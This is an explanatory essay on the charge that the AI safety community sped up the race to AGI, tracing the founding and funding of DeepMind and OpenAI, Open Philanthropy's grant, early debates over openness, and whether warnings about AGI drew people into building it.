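# How the AI safety community has answered the charge that it sped up the race to AGI

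## The charge, the people it names and how to judge a reply

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders, writers and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its critics, some of them members, charge that the community made the technology it feared, artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrive sooner or made the competition to build it worse. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some members answer that others would have done the same work anyway, some that the good outweighed the harm, and a few that the critics are right.

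Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much-quoted version of the charge on Twitter on 3 February 2023, writing that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, and has spent much of his career warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman claimed that Yudkowsky got many people, including Altman, interested in AGI, that he helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window (the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss), and that he was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's newsletter *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the text.

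Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he can speak directly about why its founders started it. He probably knew of DeepMind's early funding only at second hand, since DeepMind was another company and the funding came some years before OpenAI existed. His claim about interest in AGI is hard to check because he did not say who "us" was, and he presented the ranking, which put nobody ahead of Yudkowsky, as his own opinion. He was also teasing, and went on to joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2024), in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, took the post as partly trolling but also correct. Two months before the post, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met.

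### The community and the companies

Two movements supplied many of the community's members. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky created in about 2009. They hold that uncontrolled superintelligent AI is the gravest threat to humanity and that precise habits of thought are the best defence. The effective altruists, who emerged at about the same time, try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of them settled on AI risk. People disagree about who belongs to the community, and the answer affects the charge. Torres counts Altman and Elon Musk among the "doomers" because both have said that AGI could destroy humanity. But a computer science professor at Georgetown University remarked in Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026) that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably not call themselves rationalists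 today. If everybody who feared AGI and then founded an AGI company belongs to the community, then the community founded the AGI companies almost by definition. A defender can cheat in the opposite way, by defining the community so narrowly that it excludes every embarrassing member.

The argument centres on three companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2015. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

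### Who makes the charge

Richard Ngo gives the most detailed version of the charge in *What just happened?* (2026). He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. He writes mainly about people who do alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Capabilities work is any work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its motive. In his view, alignment researchers at all three companies also did a great deal of capabilities work, until the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning.

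Ngo is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason reliably about such large-scale consequences. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power, and that communities that excuse them should not be either. He counts himself among the offenders because he found that he had strongly downvoted an earlier critical post, which he thinks he did out of fear of alienating OpenAI. He does not think alignment researchers are less ethical than other elites. He presses them because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any comparable group does.

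In their books about the companies, Karen Hao (*Empire of AI*) and Sebastian Mallaby (*The Infinity Machine*) make related criticisms from outside the field. Ngo quotes both and disagrees with part of each. Mallaby describes the aggressive scaling that Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano favoured at OpenAI as "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". He was writing about the enlargement of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support it. Hao argues that OpenAI's own money, ideology and leadership produced the race to scale, which was never inevitable, and that OpenAI excused each more powerful model by treating AGI as inevitable. Ngo thinks she is wrong that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, and that she does not take seriously enough how steadily computing power was getting cheaper.

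Outside critics tend to make the largest claims. Torres writes that no group has done more than the doomers to speed the race, and finds it plausible that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, says that the activists who want to slow AI "have only accelerated AI development in the past" and are on course to do it again. The Georgetown professor in Ara also quotes Altman's post, but his complaint is about influence and has little to do with speed. He thinks that rationalist ideas explain why the heads of these companies talk about catastrophe, and that the talk distracts the public from harms that AI products already cause.

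Some of the people making the charge are rivals who stand to gain from it, and Altman is the clearest example. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the kind of work that Altman's company does. If Yudkowsky did more than anyone to start that work, his warnings lose some of their authority, which benefits Altman. Altman may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on him. Insiders have interests too. A commenter under Ngo's post pointed out that people pay attention to Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that someone whose scruples had kept them from joining would have had trouble getting noticed.

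### The terms the replies depend on

Replaceability is the degree to which, if a person or group had not acted, someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon. If one laboratory publishes a method in January and a second would have found it in June, the first brought the method forward by five months, however important the method was.

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware, money or known ideas that somebody could later exploit all at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. Suppose every company stopped large training runs for five years while chip-makers kept producing more and better chips. A company could then put five years of accumulated hardware into a single model, and the model's abilities might jump before anybody had learned to control models of intermediate ability. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already discussing hardware of this kind in 2008.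 People later used the idea to argue for moving fast now, so that less would be left over for a jump.

Differential progress means advancing alignment by more than one advances capabilities. One way to express this is in months. If a piece of research brings a solution to the alignment problem forward by *a* months and AGI forward by *c* months, the time between the two grows by *a* − *c* months, and the research makes differential progress only if *a* is larger than *c*. Nobody can observe either number. A researcher who wants to believe that *a* is larger will usually find a scenario in which it is, and Ngo thinks this happened often, especially inside the companies.

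Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare a language model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those marks to predict what people will like. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF as a step towards AI that does what people want. Such a model is also a much better product, so RLHF can count as both alignment research and capabilities work. Ngo and Christiano disagree about, among other things, how much it mattered to ChatGPT.

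### Six questions inside one charge

The charge that the safety community sped up the race raises at least six separate questions, and a fair-minded person could answer yes to some and no to others.

1. Did members of the community contribute to AGI development, or to the companies that pursue it? Investments, papers and employment records can largely settle this.
2. How much sooner did advanced AI arrive because of them? The answer depends on replaceability and has to be an amount of time. A contribution can be large and bring AGI forward by very little.
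3. Did they make the competition worse? Speed and rivalry can come apart. A new company that discovers nothing may still push its competitors to cut their testing short, while a discovery that helps everybody equally may leave the rivalry as it was.
4. Was the result bad on balance? Here the benefits come in, such as the alignment research that the companies paid for, and so do forecasts about overhangs. A person who wants AGI soon could answer yes to each question above and be delighted.
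5. Was it foreseeable? This turns on what people knew, or could have found out, when they acted. A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was careless, and a lucky one does not excuse it.
6. Did they break their own stated standards? One can answer this without knowing whether the world is better or worse off. It does require that the person in question held the standard. Ngo himself notes that differential progress does not seem to have guided MIRI's work very much, so it would be odd to convict MIRI of failing at it.

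Altman's post bears on contribution and speed. Torres makes the charges of contribution, speed and competition, and infers that the result was bad. Ngo bases his case on broken standards and declines to say whether the result was bad on balance, so a reply showing that the speed-up did some good would not refute his case.

A reply to the charge can be true and still answer a different question. Suppose a researcher says publicly that she will not advance capabilities, then helps her company build a chatbot that sets off a rush of investment. Critics say she broke her word. She replies that a competitor was about to release something similar within six months. Even if she can prove this, it shows only that the chatbot arrived about six months sooner than it otherwise would have. Whether she broke her promise depends on whether she stated an exception for cases where a competitor was close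 behind. Her reply also leaves open whether her company intensified the competition, since the competitor may have been hurrying because of it. These mismatches are hard to spot because critics and defenders use the word "accelerate" for all of these complaints.

Accusers do the same thing from the other side. Torres gives good evidence of contribution by showing who founded the companies, who invested in them and who met whom at which conference. But the claim that there would probably be no race without the doomers depends on what Google, Facebook or the Chinese laboratories would have done on their own, and Torres gives no account of that. Facebook had an AI laboratory whose co-founder, Yann LeCun, never accepted the community's arguments, so at least one large company was investing in the field without being persuaded by them. That does not show whether Facebook would have raced towards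 AGI without DeepMind and OpenAI to chase.

### Five tests of a reply

Five tests help in judging the replies, and they apply equally to the accusations. They measure how well someone has argued. People can argue badly against a false accusation, so a reply that fails the tests does not prove the charge. Nor does it prove motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion the reasoner wants, because showing that requires evidence about the person as well as the argument.

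**The speaker names the claim they are answering.** A LessWrong writer does this in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to an earlier post in Ngo's series. The writer sets out Ngo's view that the community made grave strategic errors when it had other options, then disputes that it had other options, since perhaps too few people shared its concerns for any other course to have worked. Readers may doubt this argument, but they can tell which part of the charge it addresses.

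**Others can check the facts.** Christiano told Ngo that he opposed scaling up GPT-2, which is evidence against Mallaby's version. It would be stronger evidence if a message from the time or a colleague with no stake in the matter confirmed it. Ngo's own account has the same weakness in places. He often acknowledges this by introducing claims about events inside OpenAI with "my understanding is", and those claims deserve less weight than the published papers he also cites.

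**The same rule applies to benefits and harms.** People break this rule without noticing. An employee of an AI company might say that her alignment research was valuable because nobody else was doing it, and that her capabilities work was harmless because somebody else would have done it. Both could be true, but if she asks who else would have done her capabilities work, she has to ask the same about her alignment research, with the same care and the same sort of evidence. Critics make the opposite mistake when they count the community's contributions to the companies but leave out its alignment research. Ngo does better, since he credits Anthropic with some valuable early research and with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

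**The speaker says what would change their mind.** Ngo asks people to state the cruxes of their decisions, meaning the beliefs that would reverse a decision if they proved false, and to admit it when one does. He thinks the defence from hardware overhangs has collapsed for practical purposes, because many people in AI safety now take seriously the idea that AI could soon advance rapidly through better software alone. But he complains that in some sense nobody can ever falsify that defence, because a defender can always imagine a counterfactual worse than what happened. The LessWrong reply comes closer to a claim that could be proved wrong. Its writer supposes that a fight over policy inside a laboratory is winnable once half the staff share the community's values, and that only 5 per cent do. In that case the community should recruit before it does anything else. The figures are only illustrations,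 but somebody could find the real ones.

**The reply fits what the speaker said before, or the speaker explains the change.** People may change their minds, but they shouldn't judge an action by a new test after it has failed the old one without saying so or giving a reason. Somebody who defended joining a company because it would stay behind the frontier, and who now defends it because the company leads, should explain what changed. Ngo's post has a small example of doing this properly. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as developers enlarge them. He later kept the sentence but added a note retracting it, with links to the evidence that had changed his mind.

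## What safety-minded people did to start DeepMind and OpenAI

Members of the AI safety community introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. The community's warnings reached Elon Musk and Sam Altman before they started OpenAI, and in 2017 one of its main funders gave OpenAI $30 million. These acts didn't all matter equally. An act was necessary if, without it, the company would not have started at about that time and in about that form. It was a contributing cause if it made the company more likely to start, sped it up or gave it more money, but the founders had other ways to get the same help. It was background if it only shaped what people believed.

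### How DeepMind reached Peter Thiel

Shane Legg was DeepMind's link to the AI safety community. He had helped popularise the term AGI, and he knew people who took the idea seriously when most researchers did not, including Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg believed in superintelligence long before he met Hassabis. He also feared it, and in 2011, about a year after co-founding DeepMind, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

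In 2010 Legg and Hassabis went to America to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligent machines, run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. There he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor and a donor to the institute. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis told the reporters that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

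Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding. However, the two accounts of the introduction may both rely on Hassabis's memory of events more than a decade earlier, since Metz and colleagues don't name their source for it and Mallaby's book is a biography of Hassabis.

The introduction was a contributing cause, but Hassabis had picked out Thiel long before they met and was determined enough that he would probably have found another way to meet him. Thiel's money was closer to necessary, because few people in 2010 were interested in AI at all, let alone in paying three people from Britain to build AGI. Nobody knows how long the founders would have kept looking for funding if he had turned them down.

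Thiel doesn't seem to have invested to make AI safer. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The AI safety community's events and contacts brought him to DeepMind, but his donations to Yudkowsky's institute aren't enough on their own to count him as a member of the community.

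Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, is more clearly a member of the safety community. When a forum poster wrote that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn called this "moderately misleading" because his fund had skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. The poster accepted the correction. Tallinn's money helped DeepMind grow but played no part in its founding.

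The founders did accept less money for the sake of safety when they sold DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. When large companies began bidding for AI researchers, he decided that he had to sell. He and his co-founders demanded that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its work on AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, and that the founders accepted Google's offer of $650 million.

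The oversight board first met in August 2015, and little came of it. Millicosm's reviewer calls the plan a complete failure, because the board no longer exists and Google now sells military technology to the government. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory in August 2026 to become its chair, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The founders' concern is hard to dismiss as only for show, because they turned down the bigger offer. But the buyer could later drop the conditions it had agreed to, which makes it hard to defend relying on them.

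### Musk's fears and Altman's proposal

Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, seems to have frightened Musk about AI early on. According to Metz and colleagues, the two had lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, and Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was speechless, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He later funded OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival.

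Other people in the community added to Musk's alarm. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The book, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than they are. In January 2015 Musk attended an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and pledged $10 million for research. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, had asked him for the money.

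Altman was reading the same material. Early in 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He thanked Dario Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser (then head of MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky for reading drafts. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later gave OpenAI its $30 million.

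Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founding emails public, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. A LessWrong compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, begins with a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI under Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. In June he sent Musk a fuller plan to build the first general AI, use it to empower individuals and make safety a first-class requirement, and Musk agreed.

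Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI in May 2015, before the quarrel at the center of the best-known story of its origin. As Metz and colleagues tell it, Musk fell out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at Musk's birthday party that July. Page looked forward to a world in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", an insult Musk later described as the last straw. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI grew out of that dinner. The quarrel may have made Musk keener on the idea Altman had already proposed.

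Musk also distrusted Hassabis. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI released during the lawsuit, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In early 2018 Brockman urged Musk to support more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." These emails are better evidence of what the founders told one another than of their motives, because people trying to keep a rich backer's support tend to write what he wants to read.

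OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, a figure Musk had pushed for, but it received much less. In Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk was suing OpenAI when it gave those numbers, so it had a reason to make his share look modest.

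Altman's proposal was as close to necessary to OpenAI's founding as anything in the record, since he began the discussion and kept it going. Musk's money and name probably come next, because a different backer might have wanted a different kind of organisation. Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and the safety-minded readers of Altman's drafts also contributed. Without them Musk and Altman might still have wanted to compete with Google, but their reason would have been different, and perhaps their recruits too. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei was there when OpenAI was founded and had ties to effective altruism.

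Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision rests mainly on Altman's own word. The documents show a more direct link to Bostrom. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* writes that Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The commenter gives no source, but what Musk and Altman published at the time confirms that they knew the book. Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom's thinking, so he had at least an indirect influence. He may also have influenced Altman more directly in ways the emails don't show.

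### Whether Musk acted for the community

The claim that the community founded OpenAI depends heavily on Musk, and it isn't obvious that the community is responsible for what he did. He can be counted as part of it because he accepted its main argument, attended its events and paid for its research. But he was also angry about losing DeepMind to Google and about his quarrel with Page. In late 2017, according to Metz and colleagues, he tried to take control of OpenAI and combine it with Tesla, his car company. He left when Altman and the others resisted. Nobody who worked on AI safety had asked him to do that, and it is hard to see how the plan would have served them.

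An act can fairly count as a group's own if the group asked for it or knowingly backed it. Musk's $10 million for research meets that test because Tegmark asked for the money. The founding of OpenAI meets it in part. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark presented it as an encouraging sign that people were taking AI safety seriously, so at least one prominent member approved. Other members objected in public, some within days. It is fair to say that the community influenced OpenAI's founders and that part of it welcomed the result, but not that the community founded OpenAI.

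Defenders who count Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a success for the community's outreach can't also dismiss OpenAI as a billionaire's private whim, because the same outreach helped produce both. Critics who hold OpenAI against the community should also acknowledge the members who said the company was a mistake.

### What people said in OpenAI's first year

OpenAI planned to distribute AI widely instead of letting one company control it. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the most popular rationalist blog, attacked that plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The essay begins with H. G. Wells, who foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Alexander imagines powerful people in the following years worrying that the first nation with the bomb would be unstoppable, and deciding to solve the problem by making sure everybody got one.

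Alexander argued that openness is a good idea if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, because nobody can then use sole possession of a powerful system to dominate everyone else. But if AI is hard to control and can leap quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability, he thought openness was dangerous, because a careless developer could use the published research to reach that level first while a careful one stopped to make its system safe. Alexander thought that OpenAI was betting on the first scenario without having shown that it was the right one.

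OpenAI's founders read the objection less than a month after the launch. In early January 2016, someone whose name OpenAI has blacked out sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned him that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Musk passed it on. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He said the word "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, so it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The exchange also shows that the founders privately accepted part of the warning while the public still thought of OpenAI as the open laboratory.

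The community was divided about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, reported disagreement inside and outside the AI safety community, and thought many people had good reason to fear a small group creating AGI and choosing its values. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander directly. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects. On that view, a careless individual with a copy of the code isn't the main danger, because the individual can't afford to run it.

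In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, circulated as a working paper in 2016, Bostrom (2017) judged that more openness would mostly help society in the short term but that the longer-term effects were complex. He thought openness about safety methods looked good. But he also warned, in terms close to the charge critics make today, that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived, making it harder for any developer to win while using a safety method that slowed it down.

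The early warnings don't exactly match what happened. Alexander mainly worried that published research would help careless people, but OpenAI later kept its most powerful models to itself. By 2022 Altman was treating openness partly as a way to keep competitors out, which Alexander had not foreseen. In an email to the board that came out in the 2026 trial (reproduced in Willison 2026), Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He hoped to do it before a rival did, to discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

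Ben Hoffman came closer to the present charge in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that DeepMind, however dangerous it might have been on its own, became more dangerous once it had a credible close competitor. He also argued that OpenAI, by publishing its results, would help create more competitors, some of which might care less about safety than either company. His first point depends on how little competition DeepMind had before OpenAI. In 2012 Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid against one another to hire the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google won at $44 million, so DeepMind had rivals for researchers well before OpenAI existed. But OpenAI was unusual in aiming openly at AGI, so it could still have intensified the race to AGI even though the wider competition had already begun.

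Thoughtful people in the same circles predicted in writing that competition would cause harm, early enough for OpenAI and its funders to act, so the reply that nobody could have known is wrong. Founding OpenAI wasn't necessarily careless, though, since equally thoughtful people believed that leaving AGI to Google would be worse.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, partly defended the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He granted that most of its researchers worked on capabilities and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction. But he denied that its leaders dismissed that risk or were unaware of the dangers of a race. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Hilton's defence concerns what OpenAI's leaders believed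 and promised. It leaves open whether founding the company made the race worse, since a company can speed up a race while being aware of its dangers.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away money mainly for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its support for OpenAI is the clearest case of the community's institutions helping an AGI company, because nobody disputes that the foundation belonged to the community. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) records a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

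OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. The foundation said the case for the grant rested mainly on the partnership, and much less on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming the world arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations working only on reducing risk. A seat on OpenAI's board would let Open Philanthropy encourage alignment research, learn about the field and help safety work look respectable.

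The foundation admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI about distributing AI broadly when OpenAI launched. It said that OpenAI had since published material closer to the foundation's view, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It listed Alexander's post among its sources, so it knew the main objection.

On the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed a weakness in its own case. It had relied largely on its technical advisers for the view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most worth joining. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation deserves credit for disclosing this, and friendship doesn't make a judgment wrong. But it was deciding whether to back OpenAI while some of the people it normally consulted about such organisations worked there.

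In its stated reasons for the grant, the foundation did not discuss whether $30 million would speed up AI or intensify OpenAI's competition with DeepMind. It listed work at the frontier as a reason for getting involved, and said it broadly expected continued AI progress to be good for society. It also said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking about the size of the grant, so it may have weighed these risks in private, but outsiders had no way to know.

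Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it must have been getting something else from the grant, most obviously the endorsement of the best-known funder in AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth as much (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

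Hoffman probably underrated the money. If OpenAI received the full $30 million and counted it among its other donations, the grant made up roughly a fifth of everything it raised as a non-profit. But he was right that approval has value of its own. Open Philanthropy hoped that working with OpenAI would make safety research look more legitimate, and the partnership probably made OpenAI look more legitimate too. A young researcher worried about AI could now see that the field's largest funder had a seat on OpenAI's board.

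OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant arrived, so the grant wasn't necessary to its founding. People close to the funders have since argued that it didn't speed up OpenAI either. They say Altman was relaxed about whether the foundation joined, and that without its money he would have raised more from the original donors or created the for-profit company sooner. Critics answer that frontier research is unpredictable, so an extra $30 million buys more experiments and a better chance of a result that attracts larger investors. Neither side has produced evidence that would settle the question, though OpenAI's accounts and its fundraising plans from 2017 might.

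The defence also makes the board seat look less useful. If OpenAI could easily have done without the money, Karnofsky couldn't have got much by threatening to withdraw it, and his influence would have had to come from his vote and persuasion. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four directors, who were Karnofsky, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and he left in 2021. Supporters say that the seat led to good changes they can't describe because of confidentiality. That may be true, but nobody outside can check it, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

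Karnofsky has since acknowledged in an interview that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He didn't treat this as settling whether the grant was a mistake, but the foundation's published case for the grant had left out this downside.

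## Whether warning about AGI drew people into building it

The charge covers the community's public books and blogs as well as the grants and introductions that went to two companies, because a warning about AGI can also advertise it. To persuade readers that AGI is dangerous, a writer usually has to argue that machines can match people, that this may happen soon, and that whoever builds them will hold enormous power. Each of those claims gives an ambitious reader a reason to build AGI. The claim that nobody may be able to control the machines is a reason not to, but a reader can reject it and accept the others. A reader who accepts all of them may still start building, expecting that someone less careful will otherwise get there first.

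A commenter under the first of Ngo's *What just happened?* posts gives much the same explanation, describing the founders of AI companies as a mixture of people who doubted the danger and people who hoped that getting ahead would give them influence over it. The commenter meant this partly as a defence. If attention to AGI always sets some people racing, the community may never have been able to get much more alignment research for each advance in capabilities. But anyone who set out to publicise AGI should have planned for an effect that predictable, and the commenter doesn't show that anyone did.

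Some of the people who warned about AGI also wanted to build it. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, points out that MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team. Ngo suspects that Dai overstates this, and adds that the plan began with theory, so it would have failed without doing much harm. Even so, MIRI's example shows that people can fully accept the warning about AGI's dangers and still conclude that they should build it themselves.

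Governments can draw the same conclusion. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that superintelligence was close. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that the United States must win the race and predicted that Washington and Beijing would both "wake up" and spend massively to win it. An official who believes that prediction has a reason to help make it true. Aschenbrenner's investment fund has the same name as the essay, and Ngo reports that the fund recently put $400 million into a company working on a bottleneck in chip production. Readers of Ngo's post disagreed about whether the fund counts as part of the AI safety community. One said no, and another answered that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI.

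### Who says the warnings recruited them

Altman, the best-known example, counted himself among the people Yudkowsky got interested in AGI. Musk took up the cause of AI safety before he helped found OpenAI. But people explaining their own careers often prefer to give principled reasons. Ngo knew the arguments about risk well, but he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Another commenter under *What just happened?* suspects that most people in AI safety are, deep down, more excited by AI than repelled by it, because LessWrong grew out of a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death. The commenter admits to having no specific examples.

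Other people heard the warnings and did nothing. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, recounts how the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews heard a great deal about AI catastrophe at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and dismissed it because it sounded weird. Matthews now regrets that. People like him rarely appear in this argument, because nobody asks those who ignored the warnings what they had heard. Testimony can therefore show that the warnings influenced some important people, but not how many, or what those people would have done otherwise. Measuring the effect would require recording when researchers and investors first took AGI seriously and what they had read by then, and comparing them with similar people who had not read it. None of the writers who make the claim has published such a comparison.

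Ngo argues that the number of recruits matters less than what they did. He thinks people who thought clearly enough to take alignment seriously produced orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever researchers who didn't. In his account, they worked out what would come next, which gave everyone else a plan, and then often carried it out themselves. Such people were rare. When he joined DeepMind in 2018, the two teams there that took AGI unusually seriously, one working on safety and one on building it, both had trouble recruiting. He also credits Anthropic's rise from far behind partly to its staff taking seriously the idea that AI could soon improve itself.

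An opponent in the same discussion agrees that much of this was true in the past but expects the effect to shrink. The opponent argues that when most machine learning researchers ignored AGI, each person persuaded to take it seriously made a large difference. Now that the idea is widespread, one more recruit adds little. Ngo answers that most researchers who talk about AGI today do so because it has become respectable, and that they still don't think ahead.

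"Orders of magnitude" is Ngo's impression, and he doesn't derive it from anything. He may have formed it partly by looking mainly at the bets that succeeded. DeepMind's AGI team also believed in AGI, and for a while it was developing a huge virtual world, called Gaia, in which artificial creatures would learn intelligence by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. There is another problem with using his argument against the warnings. If these people were exceptional because they thought for themselves, some of them would have reached the same view of AGI without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

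The evidence about China is weaker. Under a post by Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that ChatGPT had drawn billions into capabilities research from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The commenter cited a recent speech in which Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI. The speech shows that a prominent Chinese scientist wanted a race after ChatGPT came out, but not that ChatGPT persuaded him. He had already moved from California to Beijing in 2020 to run a new institute for general AI, and China's government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. ChatGPT may still have led to much more spending on AI, but the commenter gave no figures for that. The comment is also relevant to the effect of warnings only if they were part of the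 reason ChatGPT existed.

### The dispute over METR's graph

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and critics now suspect that its warnings help the companies it watches. In 2025 it published a measure of AI progress called the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find each model's time horizon. They found that it was doubling about every seven months. An interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was titled *The most important graph in AI right now*.

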